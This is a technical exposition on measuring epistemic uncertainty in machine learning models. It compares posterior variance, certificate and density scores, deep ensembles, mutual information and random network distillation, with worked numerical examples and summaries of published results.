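In Bayesian linear regression, epistemic uncertainty has an exact formula, which makes it possible to see what a flat score leaves out. The model predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top f$, plus normally distributed noise with variance $s$. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/p$, where $p$ is called the prior precision. Paplhám and colleagues use this model for a one-dimensional test problem and give the posterior covariance of the weights, which describes the uncertainty that remains after training. If the noise is the same everywhere, it is

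$$\Sigma_{post} = \left(\frac{\Phi^\top\Phi}{s} + pI\right)^{-1}$$

where each row of $\Phi$ holds the features of one labelled training input. The posterior variance of the prediction at $f$ is $f^\top\Sigma_{post}f$, which is also the expected regret under squared loss.

The link between this variance and the certificate score is an original derivation, not a result from either paper. It starts from the eigenvectors $v_1,\dots,v_h$ of $\Phi^\top\Phi$, which are orthogonal and have length 1. The eigenvalue $\lambda_j$ is the sum of $(v_j^\top f_i)^2$ over the training inputs, so it measures how much data there is along $v_j$. Dividing by $s$, adding $pI$ and inverting the matrix all leave the eigenvectors unchanged. The posterior variance is therefore

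$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \sum_j \frac{(v_j^\top f)^2}{\lambda_j/s + p}$$

As $s$ goes to zero, $\lambda_j/s$ grows without limit wherever $\lambda_j$ is positive, and the corresponding term vanishes. Only the null-space terms, those with $\lambda_j = 0$, remain:

$$\lim_{s\to 0}\operatorname{Var}(f) = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{j:\,\lambda_j=0}(v_j^\top f)^2$$

Linear certificates fitted with squared error span the directions with the smallest $\lambda_j$. If there are exactly as many certificates as directions with $\lambda_j = 0$, the sum on the right is the certificate score $\lVert C^\top f\rVert^2$. The score is then the posterior variance of a linear model with noise-free labels, up to the constant factor $1/p$. A single noise-free example along a direction fixes the weight there, so 1,000 examples are no better than 10. More examples help only when the labels are noisy, because the model then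 has to average over them.

The terms that vanish in this limit also have a familiar form. If $\lambda_j/s$ is much larger than $p$, each is close to $s\,(v_j^\top f)^2/\lambda_j$. For features with mean zero and variance $\sigma_j^2$ along $v_j$, the eigenvalue is $n\sigma_j^2$, and the terms add up to

$$\frac{s}{n}\sum_{j:\,\lambda_j>0}\frac{(v_j^\top f)^2}{\sigma_j^2}$$

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance within the directions the data cover, multiplied by $s/n$. Posterior variance is therefore approximately a certificate term plus a Mahalanobis term. Collecting more labelled images of the same kinds reduces the Mahalanobis term but leaves the certificate term unchanged.

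The formula does not explain how well certificates work in practice. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz compared several scores on features from networks trained on five CIFAR-10 classes, with the other five classes as OOD inputs. Certificates had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for Bayesian linear regression and 0.60 for PCA. Squared-error certificates would be equivalent to a suitable PCA, so the gap between certificates and PCA must come from something else, possibly the loss used to fit the certificates, which for a classifier is usually not squared error.

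### An example with three features

Let $s = p = 1$, and suppose each training input has one of two feature vectors. Tabbies have (1, 0, 0) and appear 1,000 times; hairless cats have (0, 1, 0) and appear 10 times. Aeroplanes would have (0, 0, 1) but never appear. The eigenvalues of $\Phi^\top\Phi$ are 1,000, 10 and 0, and the posterior variance at a feature vector seen $m$ times is $1/(m+1)$. A single certificate lines up with the third axis. The table also includes an even mix of the first two vectors, which does not appear in the training data.

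| Input | Features | Times seen | Posterior variance | Certificate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby | (1, 0, 0) | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Hairless cat | (0, 1, 0) | 10 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Mix | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Aeroplane | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both scores are highest for the aeroplane, but only the posterior variance distinguishes the hairless cat from the tabby. It is 91 times as high for the hairless cat, while the certificate score is 0 for both. Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz describe epistemic uncertainty as inversely proportional to the density of training examples. Here, that is almost exactly true of the posterior variance but not of the certificate score.

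The mix has a certificate score of 0 because it lies in the plane that the training features span. Its posterior variance is $0.25/1{,}001 + 0.25/11$, or about 0.023, which is lower than the hairless cat's even though the training data contains no mixes. A linear model has to predict the average of its predictions for the two cats, so it needs no examples of the mix. If the true outcome for the mix differs from that average, both scores are too low.

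The result also depends on the number of certificates. A second certificate would line up with the second axis, which has the next least data. The scores in the table would then be 0, 1, 0.25 and 1, making the hairless cat look as unfamiliar as the aeroplane. Posterior variance doesn't jump in this way, because each direction contributes according to how much data lies along it.

Reducing the noise variance from 1 to 0.01 brings the two scores closer. The posterior variances of the tabby, the hairless cat and the aeroplane become 0.00001, 0.001 and 1. The hairless cat's variance is still about 100 times the tabby's, but both are now tiny compared with the aeroplane's.

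### Scores that vary with frequency

Density scores vary across the training data in this example. Measured from the origin, the squared Mahalanobis distance is 1.01 for the tabby and 101 for the hairless cat. Multiplying by $s/n = 1/1{,}010$ gives 0.001 and 0.1, close to the posterior variances in the table. The distance to the 11th nearest training feature also differs, at 0 for the tabby and about 1.41 for the hairless cat, because only 10 training images share the hairless cat's features and the next closest is a tabby. The aeroplane is also about 1.41 from its 11th neighbour, so a rare training input and an unseen one get the same score by this measure.

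If every training image has a label and the labels are about equally hard to learn everywhere, an input's frequency is a fair guide to how much evidence supports a prediction. Kazanskii and Kasianov found this guide useful on real images when they tested their neighbour rule, using DINOv2 features, on held-out pictures of ImageNet classes. The DeiT-Base classifier labelled 69.6% of them correctly, and withholding answers in sparse regions achieved 0.45 of the largest possible gain in accuracy. The neighbour distances therefore help predict errors, even though they do not depend on the classifier's predictions.

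Input frequency is a poor guide to epistemic uncertainty when one region is harder to learn than another. Suppose the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 2, with 1,000 training points in each half. The target has a single value in the lower half, while the upper half consists of 100 strips of width 0.01, each with its own value. A Bayesian linear model with one weight for the lower half and one for each strip has 1,000 labels for the first weight and about 10 for each of the others. With $s = p = 1$, its posterior variance is about 0.001 in the lower half and 0.091 in the upper half.

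A density score is the same in both halves, apart from sampling variation. Mahalanobis distance increases away from the mean of 1, but it gives 0.5 and 1.5 the same score. The 91-fold difference in uncertainty comes entirely from the target, so no score computed from the inputs alone can reproduce it.

The posterior variance reflects this difference only because the engineer built the strips into the model. If the model had a single weight for the whole upper half, its posterior variance there would also be 0.001, but the avoidable squared error would average about 1 if the strip values have a variance of 1. The posterior variance in this model depends on which inputs are labeled, not on the values of the labels, so labels that contradict the model's assumptions do not raise it. Model-based estimates can reflect the difficulty of a target only if the model can represent it.

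### When a flat score is correct

If a model has learned every familiar region well, its regret is low across the training data, so a flat score is accurate there. A score that rises on rare but well-learned inputs produces false alarms. Suppose the classifier is given an unseen animal that looks mostly like a tabby, with features (0.98, 0, 0.2). Its certificate score is 0.04, and a hairless cat's is 0, so a threshold between them flags only the new animal. With $s = 1$, the posterior variance is 0.041 for the new animal and 0.091 for the hairless cat, so any threshold low enough to flag the new animal also flags every hairless cat.

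The certificate therefore gives the better ranking for detecting unseen animals, but the posterior variance is better for deciding which prediction to check, because under the model's assumptions the expected error is larger for the hairless cat. With cleaner labels, at $s = 0.01$, the hairless cat has a variance of 0.001 and the new animal 0.04, so both scores rank the new animal higher. A larger training set has the same effect, since the variance along the second axis falls to 0.001 once the set contains 1,000 hairless cats. A flat score is a reasonable stand-in for epistemic uncertainty when every familiar region has plenty of clean labels, but a poor one when some regions have only a few noisy labels.

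### Good detection with poor ranking of errors

*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) tested whether methods that detect OOD inputs well can also identify wrong predictions when the inputs change gradually. It studied deterministic methods, which estimate epistemic uncertainty from a single pass through one network and are attractive because they are fast. In the paper's timings, one such method, DDU, took 0.49 milliseconds per image, while Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off, took 5.17 milliseconds for ten passes.

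Most of these methods alter the training of the network to prevent feature collapse, in which unfamiliar inputs end up with the same features as familiar ones. They differ in how they do this and in how they compute the uncertainty:

- DDU limits how much each layer can stretch distances, a technique called spectral normalisation. It then fits one Gaussian per class to the features and uses the negative log-density as its uncertainty.
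- MIR fits Gaussians too, but trains the network so that a decoder can rebuild the image from the features.
- DCU also fits Gaussians, after a long stage of pretraining in which the network learns to tell individual images apart.
- SNGP uses spectral normalisation like DDU, but computes the uncertainty from its predictions. It replaces the softmax layer with an approximate Gaussian process, which amounts to a Bayesian linear model on random functions of the features.

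Postels and colleagues trained five ResNet-50 networks per method on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as noise and motion blur, to the CIFAR-10 test images at five levels of severity. They call a method well calibrated if its uncertainty separates wrong predictions from correct ones. This is looser than the usual meaning, which requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, but most of these methods do not output probabilities. Their measure is again an AUROC, here the chance that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one.

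The table combines the error-ranking results with results from a separate test of OOD detection, in which the OOD inputs came from three other image datasets.

| Method | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 | Detecting STL10 | Ranking errors on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.937 | 0.758 | 0.875 | 0.850 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.885 | 0.820 | 0.686 | 0.866 |
| SNGP | 0.925 | 0.861 | 0.726 | 0.833 |
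| DCU | 0.992 | 0.921 | 0.725 | 0.794 |
| MIR | 0.916 | 0.840 | 0.752 | 0.790 |
| DDU | 0.663 | 0.638 | 0.737 | 0.673 |
| Softmax entropy | – | – | – | 0.782 |

DCU is the clearest example of a method that detects out-of-distribution inputs well but ranks errors poorly. It detects SVHN and CIFAR-100 better than any other method in the table, but ranks errors only slightly better than the entropy of an ordinary softmax output and clearly worse than a deep ensemble. MIR shows a similar but weaker pattern. DDU does not, because in this test it was poor at detection as well as at ranking errors. The ensemble was well ahead of every other method on STL10, so the advantage in detection is not general.

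The gap between DDU and the ensemble was larger in semantic segmentation, where a network assigns a class to every pixel. Postels and colleagues trained networks on midday scenes from a driving simulator, then lowered the sun step by step and added rain. The AUROC for finding misclassified pixels was 0.863 for the ensemble and 0.854 for softmax entropy. DDU reached only 0.467, so it was slightly more uncertain about correct pixels than about wrong ones. SNGP scored 0.853, about the same as softmax entropy, although Postels and colleagues write that it consistently beats softmax entropy.

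Postels and colleagues suggest that features contain a lot of information that has no bearing on whether a prediction is correct. Blur, for example, might move a picture of a cat far from the training features without changing the predicted label. They also argue, only as an intuition, that a density fitted to one network's features leaves out uncertainty about the weights because it treats them as known. Results on CIFAR-10-C are consistent with this second argument. SNGP and DDU both use spectral normalisation, but SNGP, which computes uncertainty from a Bayesian output layer, ranks errors much better (0.833 against 0.673). The two also differed in optimiser and other training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output layer.

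Preventing feature collapse did not reliably solve the problem. Postels and colleagues varied the strength of each method's regularisation on rotated handwritten digits, and only MIR clearly improved at ranking errors as the regularisation became stronger.

These results are mainly relevant to the third cause of flatness. DDU, MIR and DCU use density scores, which vary across the training data, so an objective that pushes all training inputs to one value cannot explain why these methods rank errors weakly. Postels and colleagues did not test certificates or Deep SVDD.

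However, Paplhám and colleagues later found that DDU's density score ranked regret slightly better than a deep ensemble did on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 test images, with a normalised error of 0.44 against 0.48, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. DDU's weakness may therefore be specific to shifted inputs, although the two studies also used different networks and training settings. On ImageNet, *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse of DCU's pattern, with an ordinary single network highly competitive at choosing which predictions to withhold but clearly beaten by a deep ensemble at detecting far-OOD images.

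Density scores do not always detect out-of-distribution inputs well either. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) compared methods on recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements. DDU and DUQ (which measures the distance to a learned centre for each class) did worse than all the other methods, including the plain softmax score.

Feature density can also serve as evidence about errors instead of as the uncertainty itself. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses it this way for 3D object detectors. It passes the density to a calibrator, a function that adjusts the detector's confidence to match its observed errors. The calibrator uses labelled examples to determine how much an unusual input should lower the confidence, information that a score fitted only to inputs lacks.

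## Disagreement between models, and its link to random network distillation

In Postels and colleagues' tests, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout ranked errors on corrupted images better than any of the density scores. Both methods compare the outputs of several predictors that fit the same training data. The predictors should agree on inputs where the data determine the answer, but they may differ on other inputs, and the size of the difference is used to estimate epistemic uncertainty.

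### Three ways to obtain several predictors

To build a deep ensemble, an engineer trains $M$ networks with the same architecture on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. The ensemble predicts the average of the members' softmax probabilities:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p^{(m)}$$

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) describes the members of a deep ensemble as samples from separate peaks of the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. An ensemble of $M$ members requires $M$ training runs, and $M$ forward passes for every new input.

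Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. In each training pass, dropout switches off units at random with a fixed probability. If dropout stays on after training, each pass uses a different subset of units and gives a slightly different prediction, so 30 passes provide 30 predictors. These predictors share one set of weights, so they tend to be more alike than separately trained networks. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, class the method as an implicit ensemble because its members are variations of a single model.

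A last-layer Laplace approximation keeps the feature extractor fixed and treats only the output weights as uncertain. It approximates their posterior by a Gaussian centred on the trained values, with covariance equal to the inverse of the curvature of the training loss at that point, including the prior term. Sampled weights stay close to the trained values in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data determine the weights well there, and spread out in directions where the loss is flat.

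Under squared loss with known noise, the Gaussian is exact, and the method is the Bayesian linear regression of the previous section. For the cat-dog classifier, each training image adds $p(1-p)\,\phi\phi^\top$ to the curvature, where $\phi$ holds the image's features and $p$ is the predicted probability of cat. Images that the network classifies confidently therefore constrain the weights very little. The fixed features limit what the method can detect. If the extractor gives an aeroplane the same features as a dog, the sampled output layers will agree on the aeroplane as much as on the dog.

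### Mutual information in three cases

For a classifier, the usual measure of disagreement is the mutual information, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions:

$$I(x) = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)}), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. The table shows the calculation for three cases with two members each, where each pair of numbers gives the probabilities of cat and dog.

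| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01), on an alien image | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both of the first two cases, so its entropy is the same. Mutual information distinguishes them because it is positive only when the members' predictions differ. If the second case is an animal seen from behind, zero is the right epistemic estimate. But two members might also predict (0.5, 0.5) for an aeroplane, and mutual information would again be zero.

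In the third case, the image is unlike anything in the training set, but both members confidently classify it as a cat. All three quantities are low, so no score computed from these probabilities would flag the image. A one-class score might still flag it, since it does not rely on the predictions.

Under logarithmic loss, mutual information is the expected regret of the averaged prediction. If one of the two members in the first case has the true probabilities but nobody knows which, using the right member would reduce the expected loss from 0.693 to 0.325. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives similar measures for other losses. For the Brier loss, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, the measure is the variance of the members' probabilities summed over the classes, which is 0.32 in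 the first case.

The two measures are closely related. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, approximate mutual information by a weighted variance,

$$I(x) \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_k)}{\bar p_k}$$

which is accurate when the members differ only a little. For members at (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), it gives 0.0200, and the exact value is 0.0201. The division by $\bar p_k$ means that the same variance counts fifty times as much for a class with an average probability of 0.01 as for one at 0.5.

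### When members diverge and when they agree

Training pushes all members towards the same outputs on the training inputs. Elsewhere, their outputs depend on the random starting weights and on how the architecture extrapolates. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) illustrates this with small networks fitted to four noisy points on a sine curve. The networks disagree most in the gaps between the points, where curves that fit the points equally well can still differ.

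Ensemble members can agree on an input even when it is far from the training data. If pointed ears separate the cats from the dogs in the training set, every member may learn to rely on them, whatever its starting weights. The members would then all confidently classify an image with pointed ears as a cat, even if it is otherwise unlike the training data. They share their data, architecture and training procedure, so a mistake that comes from any of these is likely to appear in every member.

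Softmax can also hide disagreement. Suppose that for a typical cat, the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 3.0 in one member and by 3.3 in the other. The probabilities of cat are then 0.953 and 0.964. Now take an unfamiliar image whose features are ten times as large in both networks. If the output layers have no bias terms, the differences become 30 and 33. The gap between the members has grown from 0.3 to 3, but both probabilities are now 1 to twelve decimal places, so the mutual information is practically zero.

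### Doubts about disagreement as a detection score

The case of two undecided members led Andreas Kirsch (2021) to propose, in an informal note, that an ensemble's epistemic uncertainty is not generally useful for OOD detection. A good classifier should arguably spread its probability evenly over the classes when it receives an OOD input. If every member learns to do this, for instance because training included some OOD examples, the members agree and the mutual information falls to zero. Improving each member would therefore make their disagreement worse at detecting OOD inputs, while the entropy of their average prediction would remain high.

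Xia and Bouganis later observed something similar in networks trained without OOD examples. They trained five ResNet-50 networks on 200 ImageNet classes and tested several scores on nine OOD datasets, ranging from semantically similar ImageNet classes to medical images and random noise. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over all nine datasets and separately for the similar classes (Near-ImageNet-200) and iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs.

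| Score | Mean | Near-ImageNet-200 | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy, single network | 85.98 | 78.18 | 89.64 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 88.21 | 79.70 | 91.05 |
| Average entropy of the members | 88.07 | 79.75 | 91.67 |
| Mutual information | 83.46 | 77.94 | 81.97 |
| Energy, single network | 88.56 | 75.96 | 90.78 |
| Average energy of the members | 90.16 | 77.60 | 92.43 |

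Mutual information did worse than the entropy of a single network, even though computing it takes five networks. On iNaturalist, its FPR@95 was 90%, compared with 59% for single-network entropy.

Xia and Bouganis attribute this to the members' own uncertainty. Members can disagree strongly only if each is confident, and on most of the OOD images they were not. Suppose two members give a slightly unusual cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 for "cat", and give an aeroplane, which is OOD, 0.6 and 0.4. The mutual information is higher for the cat (0.032) than for the aeroplane (0.020), so it wrongly ranks the cat as more likely to be OOD. The average entropy ranks them correctly, at 0.47 for the cat and 0.67 for the aeroplane.

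The exception among the nine datasets was ImageNet-O, where mutual information did best. ImageNet-O consists of OOD images chosen because a trained ResNet classifies them confidently. Xia and Bouganis suggest that ensemble members are also more confident on such images, which allows them to contradict one another.

Ensembles still improved detection. Xia and Bouganis suggest that each member's entropy is a detector that has its own errors, and that averaging the members' scores cancels some of those errors. If so, averaging should improve any good score. They tested this with energy, $-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which depends on the overall size of the logits as well as the differences between them. Logits of 5 and 2 give an energy of −5.05, and logits of −10 and −13 give 9.95, although softmax turns both pairs into the same probabilities. Averaging the energy over the five members raised the mean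 AUROC from 88.56% to 90.16%.

*Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) also supports this account. Its three independently trained networks had similar accuracy on ID images, but their false-positive rates on OOD images differed widely. Combining networks made detection better and more stable. So differences between ensemble members can help detection even when the amount of disagreement on an input is a poor OOD score for that input.

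Abe and colleagues asked whether disagreement adds any information about a shift to what the members' own uncertainty provides. They measured a network's uncertainty as $1-\sum_k p_k^2$. For an ensemble, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction exactly equals the members' average uncertainty plus the variance between them. In the first case of the earlier table, these two parts are 0.18 and 0.32, which add up to 0.5.

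Abe and colleagues trained ten ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, then tested them on other pictures of the same classes that were newly collected, taken from a different source or artificially corrupted. The variance between the members' predictions was higher on these shifted pictures than on the original test images. But it was nearly identical when they compared shifted and original pictures on which the members had the same average uncertainty. Xia and Bouganis found much the same with unseen classes, apart from somewhat higher disagreement on textures.

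The variance measures how much averaging the members' predictions lowers the Brier loss on an input. If the animal in the first case is a cat, the members' losses are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The averaged prediction has a loss of 0.5, so averaging lowers the loss by 0.32, exactly the variance. Abe and colleagues found that these reductions are correlated, image by image, with the improvement from using one larger network. They conclude that a large enough single network can match the benefits of an ensemble.

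Other results favour mutual information. Hofman and colleagues report that it performed best for OOD detection among the uncertainty measures they compared. On clinical and image benchmarks, Toure and Stephens got the highest AUROC from their weighted variance, which approximates mutual information. They also found that the quality of the posterior approximation mattered at least as much as the choice of measure. These findings are compatible with those of Xia and Bouganis if the members were more confident on OOD inputs in some experiments than in others. Mutual information should work well when each member stays confident on OOD inputs and poorly when each becomes uncertain. An engineer needs examples of the OOD inputs in question to check which of these happens.

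### Disagreement among larger models

In his later paper, Kirsch considers an ensemble whose members are themselves ensembles. The mutual information of all the networks consists of the disagreement between the sub-ensembles and the disagreement within them. As the sub-ensembles grow, their averages approach the same limit, so the disagreement between them goes to zero. An engineer who treats each large sub-ensemble as one model and measures only the disagreement between them will therefore find almost none, even far from the training data.

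To test the effect on detection, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into sub-ensembles, from 24 of size one to two of size twelve. With larger sub-ensembles, the mutual information on SVHN images shrank, and the AUROC for detecting them fell slightly. Kirsch attributes the fall to the shrinking disagreement. But lowering all scores in the same proportion would leave their ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Because the total stayed at 24, larger sub-ensembles also meant fewer of them to compare. For normally distributed outputs, a variance estimated from 24 values has a relative standard error of 29%, compared with 141% for one estimated from two values. This noise could account for at least part of the fall.

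Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network behaves like an ensemble because its layers average over many units. He trained ensembles of ten small networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and increased the width of their hidden layers. Mutual information fell on both ID and OOD images while accuracy stayed about the same. However, the AUROC for detecting Fashion-MNIST clothing images improved slightly, so lower disagreement did not mean worse detection here.

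Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by switching off some of its weights. Their disagreement came close to that of ten separately trained networks. But the entropy of their averaged prediction detected Fashion-MNIST less well than the original network's entropy did. He considers the results consistent with the hypothesis, but not proof of it.

### Random network distillation

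Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks and no labels. The target network $g$ has random weights that never change. The predictor network $u$ starts from other random weights and learns to copy the target's $K$ outputs on the training inputs. The score of a new input is the average squared copying error:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(u_i(x)-g_i(x)\right)^2$$

The target's outputs have no meaning in themselves, but the predictor can learn to match them only near the training inputs, so its error should be small for a cat and larger for an aeroplane. RND is a one-class score. Its objective is support-estimating because training pushes the error towards zero on every training input.

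*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) introduced RND to encourage artificial agents to explore unfamiliar situations, and suggested a link to ensembles. If each ensemble member is the sum of a fixed random function and a trained one, and all the labels are zero, the trained function has to learn the negative of the random function, which amounts to copying it. Each output of an RND model would then correspond to one ensemble member, and the average squared error would estimate the ensemble's variance. This argument relies on an analogy with Bayesian linear regression and covers only ensembles trained to predict zero.

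*On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result for infinitely wide networks. In that limit, half the RND error, averaged over $K$ outputs, has the same distribution as the sample variance of $K+1$ ensemble members, whatever labels the ensemble is trained on.

### Why the error matches an ensemble's variance

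The proof uses two kernels. The first, $\kappa(x,x')$, is the covariance between an untrained network's outputs at $x$ and $x'$ over random starting weights. The second, the neural tangent kernel $\Theta(x,x')$, is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs. It determines how much a training step that corrects the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. $\Theta$ depends on the starting weights and changes during training in a finite network, but it is fixed in the infinite-width limit, so the result of training has an exact formula there.

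Let $X$ be the training inputs, $Y$ their labels and $f_0$ the network before training. The trained network is

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) - a(x)^\top\left(f_0(X)-Y\right), \qquad a(x) = \Theta_{XX}^{-1}\Theta_{Xx}$$

where the weights $a(x)$ determine how the corrections at the training inputs carry over to $x$. Equation 6 of the paper prints $Y - f_0(X)$ in place of $f_0(X)-Y$, which is a sign error. At a training input with label $y$, the printed version would give $2f_0(x)-y$, while the version above gives $y$. The paper's appendix derives the correct formula, and the theorems follow from that one.

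Ensemble members differ only in $f_0$. The label term $a(x)^\top Y$ is the same for all of them, so it shifts the mean and drops out of the variance:

$$\Sigma(x) = \operatorname{Var}\left[f_0(x)-a(x)^\top f_0(X)\right] = \kappa_{xx} - 2\,a(x)^\top\kappa_{Xx} + a(x)^\top\kappa_{XX}\,a(x)$$

For one output of an RND model, the target's values $g(X)$ replace the labels. Subtracting $g(x)$ from the trained predictor gives the error

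$$\epsilon(x) = \left[u_0(x)-g(x)\right] - a(x)^\top\left[u_0(X)-g(X)\right]$$

This is the expression inside the variance above, with $u_0-g$ in place of $f_0$. Since $u_0$ and $g$ are independent and each has covariance $\kappa$, their difference has covariance $2\kappa$. The error is therefore normally distributed with mean zero and variance $2\Sigma(x)$, so half its expected square equals the ensemble's variance.

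The next step concerns the $K$ outputs, which share their hidden layers. In the limit they are nevertheless independent, because each has its own random output weights, and training one of them does not affect the others. Half the RND score is then the average of $K$ independent squared normal variables with variance $\Sigma(x)$. An ensemble of $K+1$ members has the same distribution of sample variance, because estimating the mean uses up one degree of freedom:

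$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\epsilon_i(x)^2 \;\overset{D}{=}\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m=1}^{K+1}\left(f^{(m)}_\infty(x)-\bar f_\infty(x)\right)^2 \;\sim\; \frac{\Sigma(x)}{K}\,\chi^2_K$$

The symbol $\overset{D}{=}$ means "has the same distribution as", and $\chi^2_K$ is the chi-squared distribution with $K$ degrees of freedom. An earlier corollary in the paper omits the factor of one half from its equation, although its proof divides by two. The factor changes the relative size of the two scores but not the ranking of inputs.

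A particular RND model and a particular ensemble can still give different scores, because the scores are equal only in distribution. With $K = 4$, each score has a standard deviation of 71% of its mean, so two individual models can differ a lot. With $K = 512$, it is about 6%. The theorem covers one input at a time, but the same argument works for any set of inputs taken together, so in this limit the AUROCs of the two scores on a given test set also have the same distribution.

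A linear model illustrates the result without infinite width. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with independent standard normal starting weights, and let the only training input be (1, 0). Training fits $w_1$ to the label and leaves $w_2$ at its starting value, so the ensemble's variance at a new input is $x_2^2$, regardless of the label. An RND predictor learns the target's first weight, leaving an error of $x_2$ times the difference between the predictor's and target's second weights, which are independent standard normals. The expected square of this error is $2x_2^2$, twice the ensemble's variance. A single orthonormal certificate along the second axis also gives a score of $x_2^2$.

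The theorem depends on the following assumptions:

- All networks are fully connected and infinitely wide, with an activation function whose slope is bounded.
- They use the neural tangent parametrisation, in which all weights start as independent standard normal numbers and each layer divides its sum by the square root of the number of its inputs.
- The predictor, the target and the ensemble members have the same architecture and independent starting weights.
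- The predictor and the ensemble train on the same fixed set of inputs.
- Training minimises squared error on the whole dataset at once, in infinitely small steps, until it converges.
- The matrix $\Theta_{XX}$ is invertible, so the networks can fit every training value exactly.
- The basic version has no noise term. Zanger and colleagues note that one can be added to the kernel formulas for Bayesian regression.

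The variance formula conflicts with part of Kirsch's explanation for why wide networks disagree less. He writes that infinitely wide networks converge to the same function from any random start. In this set-up they share the kernel $\Theta$, but away from the training inputs each trained network still depends on its own starting function, so $\Sigma(x)$ is generally positive there. The networks would become identical if their outputs were all zero before training. Kirsch calls the connection speculative, and his measurements do not depend on it.

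### What the result implies about labels

The previous section noted that a one-class score may fail to reflect epistemic uncertainty partly because it doesn't use labels. The variance of an ensemble has the same limitation in the infinite-width limit, where it depends on which inputs have labels but not on what the labels are. In the earlier example with 100 narrow strips, giving every strip the same value would make the target much easier to learn but would leave this variance unchanged.

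RND can also lack information that the ensemble has. In the earlier example with 1,000 labelled indoor photographs and 10 labelled outdoor ones, an RND model matches the ensemble only if it trains on the same 1,010 photographs. If it also trains on the unlabelled outdoor photographs, its error on outdoor photographs will be lower.

The result also implies that a one-class score can vary across the training distribution. The RND error and the ensemble's variance are both zero at the training inputs, because the networks fit every value exactly. Elsewhere, both depend on how far apart the training inputs are. Suppose that inputs lie on a line and both kernels are $e^{-|x-x'|}$, which is chosen for easy arithmetic and not derived from an actual network. The variance halfway between two neighbouring training inputs at distance $d$ is then $\tanh(d/2)$. This is 0.01 where tabbies lie 0.02 apart,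 and 0.10 where hairless cats lie 0.2 apart. The RND error is therefore ten times as high for a new hairless cat as for a new tabby, much as posterior variance was higher for the rarer cat in the three-feature example.

The theorem is about the variance of real-valued outputs trained with squared error, not the mutual information of a softmax classifier. The labels affect the members' average output, which determines how much of their disagreement remains after softmax. A difference of 3 between two members' logits changes the probabilities a lot when the logits are near zero, but hardly at all when they are near 30. The labels would therefore affect the mutual information even if they had no effect on the variance of the logits.

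Zanger and colleagues also modify the target so that the RND error has the variance of a Bayesian posterior. Ordinary ensemble variance does not generally have this form, because it combines two different kernels. To make them match, the new target uses the gradients of the predictor before training:

$$\tilde g(x) = \nabla_\vartheta u(x;\vartheta_0)^\top\psi^*$$

Here $\vartheta_0$ are the predictor's starting weights, and $\psi^*$ holds independent random numbers, with zeros in the positions of the last layer. The last layer's contribution to $\Theta$ equals $\kappa$, which is already the covariance of the predictor's starting outputs. The target adds the contribution of the other layers, so the error before training has covariance $\Theta$. After training, its variance is

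$$\Theta_{xx}-\Theta_{xX}\Theta_{XX}^{-1}\Theta_{Xx}$$

This is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process (a distribution over functions) with prior covariance $\Theta$ and noise-free labels. The error does not need to be halved here because its starting covariance is $\Theta$ rather than $2\kappa$. Adding the error of one output to an estimate of the posterior mean gives a random sample from the posterior, so a model with $K$ outputs provides up to $K$ samples. The posterior variance does not depend on the label values either, so the modification adds no information about how hard the target is.

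### Finite width and feature learning

In an infinitely wide network, each weight barely moves during training, and the features do not change. Networks of ordinary width learn features that suit their labels. This changes $\Theta$, so the labels can affect the variance.

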